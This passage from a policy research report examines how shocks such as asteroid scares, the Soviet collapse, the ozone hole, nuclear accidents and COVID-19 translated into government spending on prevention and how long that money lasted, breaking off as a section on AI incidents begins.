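The DART money is also an exception to Dreier's conclusion that growth came mostly at NASA's request. Congress had ordered searches since 1994 without paying much for them, then paid for a spacecraft the White House had not requested. One possible reason is that building a spacecraft employs many people in a state that some member of Congress represents, while cataloguing asteroids employs only a few astronomers.

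The mission to bring an asteroid to the Moon, meanwhile, faded away. SpaceNews (2019) noted that the extra money for the search remained.

### A telescope that kept losing

Astronomers had long wanted an infrared telescope in space, because it can find dark asteroids that telescopes on the ground miss. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed one called NEOCam. Johnson said in 2017 that ground-based telescopes would need another three or four decades to find all the objects of 100 metres or more, and that NEOCam could cut this to as little as one decade. NEOCam would have cost $150 million to $200 million a year for five or six years, at least three times the whole asteroid budget.

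NASA turned NEOCam down in January 2017. The telescope had competed for a place in a series of planetary science missions, and NASA instead chose Lucy and Psyche, two spacecraft that would explore asteroids far from the Earth. NEOCam's purpose was safety, but the judges were choosing the best science, which is much the same reason that asteroid searches had received so little money in the 1990s.

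The new budget line let NASA start a mission as planetary defence instead of entering it in a science competition, and in September 2019 the agency announced that it would build the telescope. NASA now calls it NEO Surveyor and plans to launch it in 2028. The telescope should take 10 to 12 years to complete the survey that Congress ordered in 2005, which means finishing in 2038 at the earliest, 18 years after the deadline.

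### What the mandates made possible

NASA's Office of Inspector General disagrees with Dreier about why spending rose. It says that by 2014 the agency had rapidly expanded the search in response to the 2005 law. That timing is hard to accept, because NASA spent the first five years after the law telling Congress that it could not afford a new programme. But the law could still have mattered later, once somebody in the agency wanted to use it.

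When NASA's planners became interested in asteroids in 2010, the agency already had a legal duty to search for them, a target, working telescopes and a recent study from the National Research Council. The planners did not have to devise a search or justify one. Congress had set the duty and the target after the discovery of Apophis, and the earlier survey, which grew out of the comet plan, had shown that astronomers could meet such a target. Without these advantages, NASA might have paid for a short search for a few suitable destinations and ended it with the astronaut mission. The funding continued after the mission ended, so the mission was probably not the only reason for it.

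NEO Surveyor is the best evidence for this reply, because it had no connection with astronauts and was repeatedly passed over on scientific grounds. The strongest argument for it was that NASA had a legal duty to find objects of 140 metres or more and could not finish on time with telescopes on the ground. Local interests may also have helped, since a California laboratory had proposed it. But Dreier's explanation for the increases of 2011 and 2014 does not easily account for spending on this telescope, which now takes most of the money.

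No one can prove that Shoemaker–Levy 9 and Chelyabinsk had as much effect on the search for asteroids as they are credited with. Congress had ordered its first asteroid studies in 1990, four years before the comet hit Jupiter, and George Brown's House science committee might have won a survey plan without it. Chelyabinsk did not produce a new mandate, although some House members tried in 2014 to renew the old one and called for a budget to match. The meteor has mainly served as an example. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, was still citing it in May 2025 to show the danger of undetected asteroids.

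Most of the spending therefore seems to have required the mandates and the events behind them, but its timing depended on NASA's other aims and Congress's local interests. The 2005 law would have looked like a failure after its first five budgets.

### The 2024 YR4 scare and the latest sums

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted the asteroid 2024 YR4, which soon appeared to have about a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The odds rose for a time, and newspapers around the world reported on them. By early 2025 further observations had ruled out a serious threat.

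The House space subcommittee held a hearing on planetary defence that May. According to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), Babin told members that NASA had found only 44 percent of the objects it was supposed to have found by 2020. Republicans and Democrats both supported the programme, but two weeks earlier the White House had proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 percent and its science budget by 47 percent. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, warned that the cuts and staff losses would weaken planetary defence. Members were trying to keep the existing programme rather than arguing for a new one in response to the scare.

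The White House spared the main asteroid project, the NEO Surveyor telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $304.2 million for planetary defence in 2026, including $266.3 million for the telescope. That left $37.9 million for everything else in the programme, less than the search alone had received in 2014. NASA expected to ask for $346.3 million in 2027 but only $81 million in 2028, because the telescope would be almost finished by then and NASA had planned no other asteroid mission to replace it.

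Kiraly (2026) reports in *You just saved NASA's budget* that the spending bill Congress passed in January 2026 gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. This is the latest sum Congress has enacted for the telescope. The scare may have helped, but Congress also raised funding for many other science projects, including the Roman Space Telescope, which has nothing to do with asteroids and received almost twice the requested amount.

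For 2027 the White House again proposed cutting NASA's science budget by almost half. It kept NEO Surveyor and two other missions that were close to launch, all three of which had begun under earlier presidents (Dreier, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, 2026). A mission near completion is expensive to abandon, which explains the telescope's survival at least as well as the asteroid 2024 YR4 does. The overall request for planetary science was $1.875 billion, 26 percent below what Congress had provided for 2026 (House Science Committee, *A Review of the President's Budget Request*, 2026).

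The House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor in May, SpacePolicyOnline reported in *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The full House had not voted on the bill by November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. That day a Senate subcommittee released its own version. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that this version would give NASA's science programmes $7.43 billion, nearly twice what the White House wanted.

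The office that coordinates this work has shrunk. Its first head retired in 2025, leaving one full-time federal employee and fewer than ten people who help part-time. NASA's auditors also counted one full-time employee in 2014, when the budget was about an eighth as large.

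## Shocks that released little money and what made the difference

NASA's asteroid budgets show that a shock may not lead to much new spending. The agency's request also jumped in early 2010 without a shock. The Soviet collapse and the ozone hole are weaker evidence than they look, because writers chose to study them partly for what happened afterwards.

### Why successes mislead

Studying only the shocks that led to new money for prevention can't show what made the difference. Suppose 100 shocks reveal a danger, ten lead to new money, and experts had a proposal ready in nine of those ten. If experts also had a proposal ready in 81 of the 90 failures, the share is 90 percent in both groups, and the proposal made no difference. If they had one in only nine of the failures, half the shocks with a proposal brought money (nine of 18), against one in 82 of the others, and the proposal mattered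 a great deal. A historian who studied only the ten successes couldn't tell which was true. Nor could the historian tell how often shocks bring money, because the ten successes would look the same whether there had been ten shocks or 100.

To reduce selection bias, this section adds two nuclear accidents and a pandemic, chosen without regard to whether money followed. They are still not a random sample, because all three are famous and shocks that changed nothing tend to leave few records.

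### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, attributes much of the fear to conflicting official statements and to *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident that had opened 12 days earlier. President Carter's commission led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. The industry founded and paid for its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance so that managers felt pressure from their peers. As with the ban on CFCs, companies paid much of the cost.

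Other governments took little action. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed its safety standards but left them voluntary. No treaty followed. The accident had harmed nobody abroad, and it exposed faults that Americans could fix themselves.

Even the domestic effect is easy to overstate. The Option Space links the accident to a wave of cancelled reactors and a lack of new approvals until 2012. But according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research group's list drawn from the history of technology, American safety rules were already tightening before the accident, and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants.

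The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions through the IAEA, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them in an emergency. The Option Space credits the agency with this speed. The Soviet Union was already a member, the agency employed both nuclear experts and treaty drafters, and neither side in the Cold War would readily have attended a conference called by the other.

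An existing institution was not enough, though. The 2011 Fukushima accident got the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan, even with the IAEA in place. Fukushima did most of its harm inside Japan. The two conventions were also already in force, so governments had less left to agree on.

The Chernobyl conventions cost little because promising to warn neighbouring countries requires almost no spending until an accident happens. The expensive part was the relief work of relocating about 116,000 people at first and another 210,000 later. Neither review was designed to trace budgets. They record rules, treaties and reactor closures but no new public programme to prevent accidents, so the two nuclear cases are better evidence about regulation than about spending.

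### What COVID-19 paid for

COVID-19 allows a direct comparison between spending on a disaster in progress and spending to prevent the next one. The US federal government provided about $4.65 trillion for relief and recovery, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2025).

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that the pandemic was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, partly because officials knew of it before the public did. US health agencies had begun to respond by January 7, 2020, but most Americans paid little attention until February or March. This standard is strict enough to exclude the ozone hole too, which scientists reported in May 1985 and the public noticed that autumn. It seems better to keep both as cases, though neither was as abrupt as an earthquake.

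DeLeo and colleagues also measured attention by counting mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They related these counts to the number of cases worldwide and report that every additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases raised mentions in Congress by almost 70 percent and stories in the *Times* by more than 300 percent. These figures probably understate the effect, because in a standard model of this kind their estimate for Congress would mean that mentions doubled. The data cover only the first nine months of the pandemic, so they cannot show how long the attention lasted.

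Between March and August 2020 Congress passed eleven laws on the pandemic, ranging from $8.3 billion for government agencies to a $2 trillion economic package. None changed existing policy to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the crisis receded, perhaps with more money for preparedness.

The White House first proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in President Biden's Build Back Better package, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. In September 2021 it published a ten-year, $65.3 billion plan, and Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal* reports that it hoped to get the first $15 billion from the same package. The House bill originally contained $15.8 billion. When Democrats halved the package from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion,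 they cut preparedness by about four-fifths, to $3 billion, as KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* shows. The Hill's figure for the smaller bill is $10 billion, apparently because it includes $7 billion for state and local health departments. The Senate never passed the smaller bill.

In March 2022 the administration asked for more, requesting $88.2 billion over five years (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). That was about 1.9 percent of what the government had provided for pandemic relief. The largest shares were $40 billion for vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment and $28 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The administration wanted mandatory funding, which would not have needed a new vote every year.

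The spending law of December 2022 provided no major new money for pandemic preparedness. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reports that the law also left out $10 billion the administration wanted for fighting COVID-19. Republicans answered that earlier pandemic laws had already provided billions. They had a point, since some of that money went to vaccines and health departments that would also help in another pandemic, which makes relief spending hard to separate from prevention.

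Congress did reform policy in the same law. *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023) describes the first set of changes across the health agencies since the pandemic began, including a new White House office to coordinate preparedness. Mello and colleagues argued in *The Public Health Fixes That Missed the Omnibus* that the spending law dealt only narrowly with what determines preparedness. DeLeo and colleagues were therefore right about the reform, but most of the investment they thought might come with it did not follow.

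A year after asking for $88.2 billion, the White House reduced its request to $20 billion over five years (Government Executive, *Coronavirus Roundup*, 2023). Congress approved much smaller increases. Its March 2024 spending package added $65 million for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments, and $15 million for the national stockpile, but took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money (Axios, 2024).

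Congress adopted little of the 2022 request, as the yearly budgets show. BARDA is part of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency agency. ASPR's operating plan for 2026 lists $3.2 billion for developing, buying and storing medical supplies, 2 percent more than in 2025 (ASPR, 2026). The White House had wanted to add $8 billion a year to that work and $5.6 billion a year to the CDC's funding. The CDC's core programmes received $9.2 billion for 2026, $21 million less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). For 2027, ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* shows a proposed cut in BARDA's funding from $1.05 billion to $654 million.

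The agencies still say they need far more. In July 2026 they estimated that preparing medical countermeasures would take $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and that funding at the proposed 2026 level would leave them $33.5 billion short (ASPR, 2026). They did not weigh other uses of the money, so the estimate is closer to a wish list than a budget. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the estimate lacked a cohesive plan of action (*Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*).

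### Five conditions for a treaty

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to find out when "warning shots" lead to international agreements. In writing on AI, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that reveals the danger of a much worse one. The review proposes five conditions:

- an existing institution with technical expertise and enough standing to bring countries together;
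- clear evidence of what caused the event;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political incentives that favour cooperation;
- a solution ready for use.

The review includes Three Mile Island, so it doesn't study only successes. But it explains treaties rather than budgets, and it calls its own conclusions a rough map. The writer also judged the conditions knowing how each case had ended. This hindsight matters most for political incentives, because the best evidence that governments' interests were aligned is usually that they signed an agreement. Some judgments are also too generous. The review lists a fund for developing countries among the solutions already available when scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, but governments did not agree on the fund until 1990.

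A shock that leads to a treaty does not necessarily release much money. COVID-19 led governments to adopt the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness in 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States. But the pandemic brought little American money for prevention. The Soviet collapse brought money within months through an ordinary act of Congress.

### Seven cases compared

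The budget histories suggest three more conditions: an agency that wants the programme, an account with money that officials are allowed to spend on it, and a cost that is small relative to that account. The table shows which of the eight conditions each of the seven cases met. The entries are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Condition | Soviet collapse | Ozone hole | Shoemaker–Levy 9 | Chelyabinsk | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
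|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Not until 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Origin in dispute |
| Harm across borders | Possible | Possible | Possible | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned politics | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | For relief only |
| Ready solution | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
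| Agency that wants it | Not at first | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Account to draw on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Small price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Public money for prevention | Up to $400 million in transfers | About $10 million for flights, later a small fund | $3 million a year, three years later | No clear rise | Unclear | Unclear | Small rises |

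Most of the conditions for a treaty do not distinguish the funded cases from the others. Experts had a proposal ready in nearly every case, including one for the search that NASA declined to fund properly after the comet. Chernobyl and COVID-19 did the most harm across borders, but neither is known to have brought much new money for prevention. Uncertainty about the cause even helped the ozone researchers, because governments paid for the Antarctic flights to find out what was destroying the ozone. Political alignment does distinguish Nunn–Lugar from pandemic preparedness, but that is nearly the same as saying that Congress voted for one and not the other.

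The conditions related to money explain the difference better, though none of them is enough alone. Money seems to follow a shock fastest when the people who want the programme can reach funds that already exist. After Shoemaker–Levy 9, the cost was small and NASA had a science budget, but the managers who controlled it preferred other research. After COVID-19, the health agencies badly wanted the programme, but no existing account was large enough, so they needed Congress to find new money. In the two cases where a shock clearly released money quickly, the programme's supporters could use existing funds. Senators who wanted to secure Soviet weapons could redirect defence money that Congress had already approved, and NASA's ozone scientists could draw on an existing programme.

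A proposal's cost mattered relative to the budget account that would fund it, not relative to the harm it addressed. The government provided $4.65 trillion for pandemic relief, but Congress did not agree to spend a fiftieth of that on preparedness. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters rewarded relief spending and ignored prevention spending. The Chelyabinsk meteor met almost every condition for releasing money, but the White House had already decided to increase funding for the asteroid search, and the NEOCam telescope, which still needed money, was too expensive for the asteroid budget.

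A willing agency can also lead the government to spend money in the wrong place. Birkland argues that emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon did reasonably well on September 11, 2001, and that the worse failures were in intelligence, military planning and immigration control. Yet the attacks led the federal government to emphasize emergency response more. Its grants paid for specialized equipment for local crews, but it spread them so widely that smaller cities had plenty while New York and Washington did not have enough.

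### Three tests of cause

A rise in spending after a shock may have had another cause. The simplest check is to find out when officials settled the sum. Officials settled NASA's 2014 request before the Chelyabinsk meteor, so the meteor was not the reason for it. Checking dates also catches errors about treaties. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention among the results of the ozone hole, although governments signed it two months before the British paper came out. The coup could have prompted the Nunn–Lugar funding, since nobody appears to have asked for that money earlier. But dates can't prove that a shock caused the spending, because a request that came after an event might have come anyway.

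Another check is to compare the increase after a shock with the trend before it. Suppose a programme's budget grows by 20 percent a year and reaches $144 million. A shock occurs, and the next budget is $173 million. Comparing only those two years would attribute the $29 million increase to the shock, although the earlier trend predicts all of it. American nuclear regulation seems to fit this pattern, since the rules were already tightening before Three Mile Island. The asteroid budget had also risen more than fivefold between 2009 and 2012, before the Chelyabinsk meteor. The test works poorly for the many budgets that stay flat for years and then jump, because they have no smooth trend to extend.

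The most convincing way to check a shock's effect is to look at a similar place or year that had no shock, such as the communities without floods in Gallagher's study. But news of a comet hitting Jupiter or a hole in the ozone layer reaches every government at once, so no country can serve as that comparison. Researchers can still compare years, and the asteroid request of 2010 shows that a large rise can happen without an impact. They can also compare how countries reacted to the same news. Three Mile Island made nuclear power a bigger political issue in Sweden, where people were already arguing about it, whereas Japanese officials stayed calm despite an intense public reaction. This comparison shows how much local politics mattered, but not what either country would have done without the accident.

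### What seven cases cannot settle

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the seven cases cover at most seven of them. Many rules would therefore fit the table equally well, including implausible ones. The rule that money comes fastest when supporters of the spending can access existing funds came from these cases, so testing it requires other cases.

The cases are also not independent. The comet and the meteor both affected the same small NASA programme. The industry body that American nuclear companies created after Three Mile Island became the model for an international one after Chernobyl, which suggests that an early shock can prepare the response to a later one. A case that looks like a failure after two years may look different after ten. Nearly all the budget evidence is American, so it reflects a system in which the president requests money and Congress decides.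 A parliamentary government that controls its own majority could provide money sooner after a shock, or refuse it with less argument.

A better study would list the shocks before looking at any budget. DeLeo and colleagues have already done part of this for infectious disease, with a series covering SARS, avian flu, swine flu, Ebola and COVID-19. They found that attention did not simply follow the number of people who fell ill. Avian flu, which infected no more than about 120 people a year, measurably increased mentions in Congress, while swine flu, which made hundreds of thousands ill in 2009, had no clear effect. Adding each year's preparedness budget to the series would show how often an outbreak passed without a change in funding, and whether the outbreaks Congress talked about most were the ones it spent money on.

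## How long the money lasted

The extra flood insurance that Americans buy after a flood is gone within about nine years. Public programmes can fade in the same way, but those that followed the Soviet collapse, the ozone hole and the comet were all still funded twenty years later, though some were by then addressing other dangers.

### Measuring persistence

Persistence means how much of the spending that followed an event remains years later, after inflation. A simple measure divides yearly spending ten years after the event by the highest yearly spending in the first three years, with both in the same year's prices. A result of 50 percent means the programme buys half as much as it did at its early peak.

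From 1998 until about 2010, NASA spent roughly $4 million a year on its asteroid search. US consumer prices rose by about 34 percent in that time, so $4 million in 2010 bought what $3 million had bought in 1998. Inflation had cut the budget's purchasing power by a quarter without anyone voting for a cut. By Dreier's figures, NASA spent only $3.3 million in 2008, worth about $2.5 million in 1998 prices.

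After the coup in Moscow in August 1991, Congress approved up to $400 million for threat reduction in each of the next three fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* lists $443.4 million for the Pentagon in fiscal year 2001, ten years after the coup. Prices had risen by 26 percent since 1992, so that was worth about $351 million in 1992 dollars, or 88 percent of the early peak. The $403 million for fiscal year 2002 would be 79 percent of the peak after adjusting for inflation.

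These are the sums Congress authorized. The Pentagon was slow to spend them and had paid out only about $50 million by mid-1994. A ratio based on payments would probably show the programme growing several times over, but only because the early delays had ended.

The ozone hole is harder to fit because there was no international fund in the three years after 1985 to serve as a baseline. The count can instead start in 1991, when the Multilateral Fund's first budget began. The Fund lists $160 million for 1991–93, or about $53 million a year, and $475.7 million for 2000–02, or about $159 million a year. After inflation, the later figure is about 235 percent of the 1991–93 level. But the first budget was small, and it could rise to $240 million if China and India joined, which would reduce the result to about 157 percent. Starting from the next round, when the budget reached $510 million, gives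 91 percent.

The table sets these results beside the asteroid budgets after the comet and after the meteor.

| Programme | Highest yearly sum in first three years | Yearly sum ten years on | Ten-year sum in the earlier prices | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat reduction (Pentagon only) | $400 million (1992) | $443 million (2001) | $351 million | 88% |
| Multilateral Fund from 1991 | $53 million (1991–93) | $159 million (2000–02) | $126 million | about 235% |
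| Multilateral Fund from 1994 | $170 million (1994–96) | $191 million (2003–05) | $154 million | 91% |
| Asteroid search after the comet | $1.5 million (1995–97) | about $4 million (2004) | about $3.3 million | about 220% |
| Planetary defence after the meteor | $50 million (2016) | $138 million (2023) | $109 million | 217% |

The asteroid results are the least meaningful, although they look the most impressive. After the comet, spending doubled from almost nothing but was still below what Shoemaker's group had asked for. After Chelyabinsk, most of the growth paid for spacecraft that had little to do with the meteor. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts spending on ground-based observations at about $40 million a year at the time of NASA's 2024 budget request. Spending was almost the same in 2014, but inflation had since cut what that money could buy by about 23 percent.

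The Pentagon's figure, by contrast, is too low, because part of the work moved to other departments. In 1996 the Energy Department took over the programme to protect nuclear materials, with $70 million, and the State Department received $33 million for a Moscow centre employing weapons scientists. By 2012 the three departments together had about $1.03 billion for work in the former Soviet Union. After inflation, that was about 158 percent of the 1992 sum, while the Pentagon's share alone was 78 percent of it.

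The measure also leaves out every shock that led to no programme. For example, persistence can't be calculated for the preparedness plan that the White House proposed during the pandemic, because Congress never funded most of it. The results therefore describe only how long money lasts once it has started, and those cases are more favourable than shocks in general.

### Attention went first

Attention is harder to measure than money. DeLeo and colleagues counted attention in Congress and the *New York Times* for only the first nine months of the pandemic, and Grundmann counted ozone articles only in the weeks before the Montreal Protocol. Nobody seems to have published a ten-year count of hearings or articles about Soviet weapons or asteroids.

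Rougher evidence suggests that attention faded much sooner than the money did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sense of immediate crisis over Soviet weapons passed in 1992 and 1993, before the Pentagon had spent much. House and Senate committees held hearings within weeks of the Chelyabinsk meteor, but a 2014 effort to renew NASA's survey mandate achieved little. In New Orleans, concern about flood protection collapsed within three years of Katrina.

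Congress approved $400 million for threat reduction for 1994 and again for 1995. If alarm had driven the yearly votes, the budget should have fallen by 1994. The funding continued partly out of habit, since the Pentagon planned to keep requesting a sum that Congress had already accepted, but habit doesn't explain why it continued after opponents later attacked it.

### A line of its own

From 1994, threat reduction was funded by its own appropriation instead of by transfers from other defence accounts. This let opponents single it out for attack, but it also let them change what the programme did without ending it.

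The United States was helping to build a plant at Shchuch'ye, in Russia, to destroy chemical weapons. The House Armed Services Committee had tried to cut the plant's funding for 1998 and 1999. The House prevailed for 2000, when Congress stopped all construction money and told the Pentagon to improve security at Russian chemical weapons stores instead. Congress still approved the full $475.5 million that the administration had requested for threat reduction as a whole.

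The budget line also survived when projects neared completion. President George W. Bush asked for only $348 million for 2008, mostly because the Shchuch'ye plant, which Congress had resumed funding, was almost finished. Congress added $80 million and put much of it into preventing the spread of biological weapons. If a stand-alone grant had funded the plant, the money would probably have ended when the plant was finished.

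NASA started its infrared asteroid telescope only after planetary defence had a budget line, so the telescope did not have to compete again on scientific merit.

### A treaty with regular rounds

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments refill the Multilateral Fund every three years. An expert panel estimates what developing countries will need to meet their obligations, and the parties then negotiate a sum and divide it among the donors. A government that wants to stop paying therefore has to tell the other parties on a known date, when they already have an estimate of the need, and none of the American programmes discussed here has this protection.

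The budget stayed between $450 million and $573 million a round from 1994 to 2023, through several changes of government in every large donor country. Regular rounds protected the fund from abolition but did much less to protect it from inflation. Like the asteroid search's budget, the fund's budget lost value over time, and the 2021–23 budget was worth about 45 percent less than that of 1994–96.

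For 2024–26 governments raised the budget to $965 million. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an environmental policy group, had argued in its *Replenishment Report* (2023) that the sum needed was comparable to earlier budgets after inflation. It cited the $455 million that governments approved in 1994, which would be about $935 million in 2023 prices. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, only $525.6 million of the new budget was to come from new contributions, at $175.2 million a year. Another $428.7 million was to come from the previous round's contributions and other sources, and $10.7 million from interest.

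### People who depend on the work

A contractor's need for work can help bring in money, as Dreier argues happened with DART, but only while the project lasts. In 2019 NASA expected planetary defence funding to fall from $150 million in 2022 to $99.5 million in 2023, once DART was over. Funding in 2023 was actually $137.8 million because the telescope had taken DART's place. It will fall again when the telescope project ends.

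The evidence on threat reduction is more about commitment than jobs. In *Sen. Sam Nunn* (Budjeryn 2017), Nunn said the programme owed much to military officers, Pentagon civilians and nuclear laboratory staff, but gained momentum only after Bill Clinton became president and his defence secretary, William Perry, took a personal interest. The rate of spending rose sharply by the mid-1990s, which fits Nunn's account, but by then Russia and the other republics had also signed the agreements that most projects needed.

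### What September 2001 added

A later shock can renew the case for an old programme. In early 2001 the new Bush administration cut the Pentagon's budget request for threat reduction by nearly 10 percent, to $403 million, and ordered a review of all such aid to Russia. The review concluded that most programmes worked well. After the attacks of September 11, almost every analyst who followed the subject linked Russian weapons to terrorism. In June 2002 the United States promised up to $10 billion over ten years in a partnership with other large economies.

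Experts warned Congress in 1996 that terrorists might get nuclear or chemical material from poorly guarded Russian sites. In January 2001, an Energy Department task force called the possible theft or sale of Russian weapons "the most urgent unmet national security threat". The September 11 attacks made this existing argument vivid, much as the Soviet coup attempt had done ten years before.

The Pentagon's total rose only a little, to $450.8 million in 2004, which was still about 5 percent less than in 2001 after inflation. The attacks had a much larger effect on how the money was spent. Spending on the Shchuch'ye plant rose from $50 million in 2002 to $200.3 million in 2004, and spending on preventing the spread of biological weapons rose from $17 million to $54.2 million. Money for destroying Russia's long-range missiles, bombers and submarines fell from $133.4 million to $57.6 million.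 Not all of this was due to the attacks, since the dispute over the plant was already years old. Still, a programme Congress had created to deal with the Soviet arsenal was turning into one against terrorism, and some analysts thought it was neglecting its original job.

Each new purpose gave the programme new supporters, which is probably why it lasted. The added purposes also make its survival hard to interpret. Congress approved $508.2 million for 2012, but by then an increasing share of the money was going to biological security and to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

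### New leaders with other aims

Republicans won the House in 1994, and many of them doubted that threat reduction was worth the money. For 1996 the administration asked for $371 million. The House Armed Services Committee cut this to $200 million, the Senate supported the full request, and Congress settled on $300 million. Congress also barred spending the money on environmental cleanup and officers' housing. Nunn and Lugar had dropped both uses in 1991 to get their law passed, but Congress had later allowed them.

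The cut was smaller than it looks, because $103 million of work moved to the Energy and State Departments that year. With the Pentagon's $300 million, the total was $403 million, almost exactly what it had been before. The new majority had prevented an increase, but by 1999 the Pentagon's share alone was above $440 million.

President Bush's cut in 2001 was smaller, and by 2004 the Pentagon's total was back above its 2001 level in dollars. Neither change of leadership came close to ending the programme. New leaders found it easier to redirect money to projects they preferred, and the programme was by then broad enough to include such projects.

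### The recipient's refusal

Russia ended its part of the programme while American money was plentiful. Congress had approved $522.5 million for 2011 and $508.2 million for 2012, the highest sums in dollars since 1992, and the White House wanted $519.1 million for 2013.

Lugar went to Moscow in the summer of 2012 to ask for an extension of the programme in Russia. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016), he recalled that the foreign ministry was willing to discuss one, but the "war office" was not interested and wanted the Americans to finish and leave. He said the programme ran out around June 2013.

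Nunn thought the Americans shared the blame because, as Russia grew more sensitive about being the "supplicant", the United States had remained the dominant partner for too long instead of moving towards a more equal arrangement. Krepon's simpler explanation, in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P*, is that the programme was possible only while Moscow needed help and Washington felt generous, and that by the time he wrote, President Putin and majorities in both houses of Congress thought it unnecessary. At least for 2012, the budgets support the Russian part of this explanation better than the American part, because Congress was still funding the programme when Russia lost interest.

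The crisis of 1991 had made Moscow willing to accept help. That willingness disappeared as the Russian state recovered, and American money could not replace it. The Pentagon's programme continued elsewhere because it had already begun work in other countries. The asteroid search does not have this weakness because it needs nobody's permission.

### When the job was done

Some projects were no longer needed once they had succeeded. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear warheads left to remove after 1996. NASA kept searching for asteroids after finding 90 percent of the largest ones, because Congress had already given it a harder target.

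The Multilateral Fund also continued after finishing its original task. Developing countries have completely phased out CFCs and halons with its help, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Many of them had switched to HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less, and the fund expects those to be gone by 2030. In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the treaty to HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so part of the fund's money now goes to slowing climate change. By October 2026 the fund had approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

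### Finished or forgotten

A programme's budget can fall because its work is nearly finished or because people no longer care about the danger. Telling these apart requires comparing spending with an estimate of the remaining work made by someone who doesn't set the budget. If both fall together, the work is nearing its end. If spending falls but the remaining work doesn't, fading concern is one possible reason among several.

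The American threat reduction programme in Russia stopped with work still to do, while Congress was funding it at close to record levels. In its request for 2011, the Pentagon still planned to help move about 48 trainloads of warheads to storage or dismantlement in a year. Russia may have gone on moving them at its own expense.

The latest round of the Multilateral Fund is harder to classify. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that governments meeting in Kigali in late 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million left over from earlier. New contributions fell by almost a third from the previous round. According to allAfrica's account of the talks, the expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed budget covers 41 to 57 percent of that.

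The work is unfinished, and countries are unlikely to forget it because the treaty requires new contributions every three years. The same article mentions worries about strained national finances. The fund also had $335 million available to carry forward, about a third of its previous budget, which suggests a less gloomy explanation, that countries could not use the money as fast as the panel assumed. The panel expects the need to fall to between $600 million and $700 million by 2033–35, but it estimates $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–32, so a gradual decline should not have started yet.

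Flood insurance is a much clearer case of forgetting, because the river is as likely to flood in the tenth year as in the first. Forgetting can hardly explain the shortfall in pandemic preparedness funding, because Congress refused most of the money in 2022, while COVID-19 was still spreading.

None of the programmes in the table ended because people forgot the event that prompted it. This is partly a selection effect, since each programme in the table had already lasted long enough to have a budget, staff and a later purpose. Loss of interest probably does more harm earlier, in the year or two when a proposal still needs its first appropriation.

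## What governments have spent after AI incidents so far

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text, and more than a million people tried it within a week. The release caused no injuries or damage, and like the comet that hit Jupiter, it counts as a focusing event only because of what it revealed. Officials and the public learned at about the same time how capable such systems had become, and some began to worry about what stronger ones might do.

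### The money that followed ChatGPT

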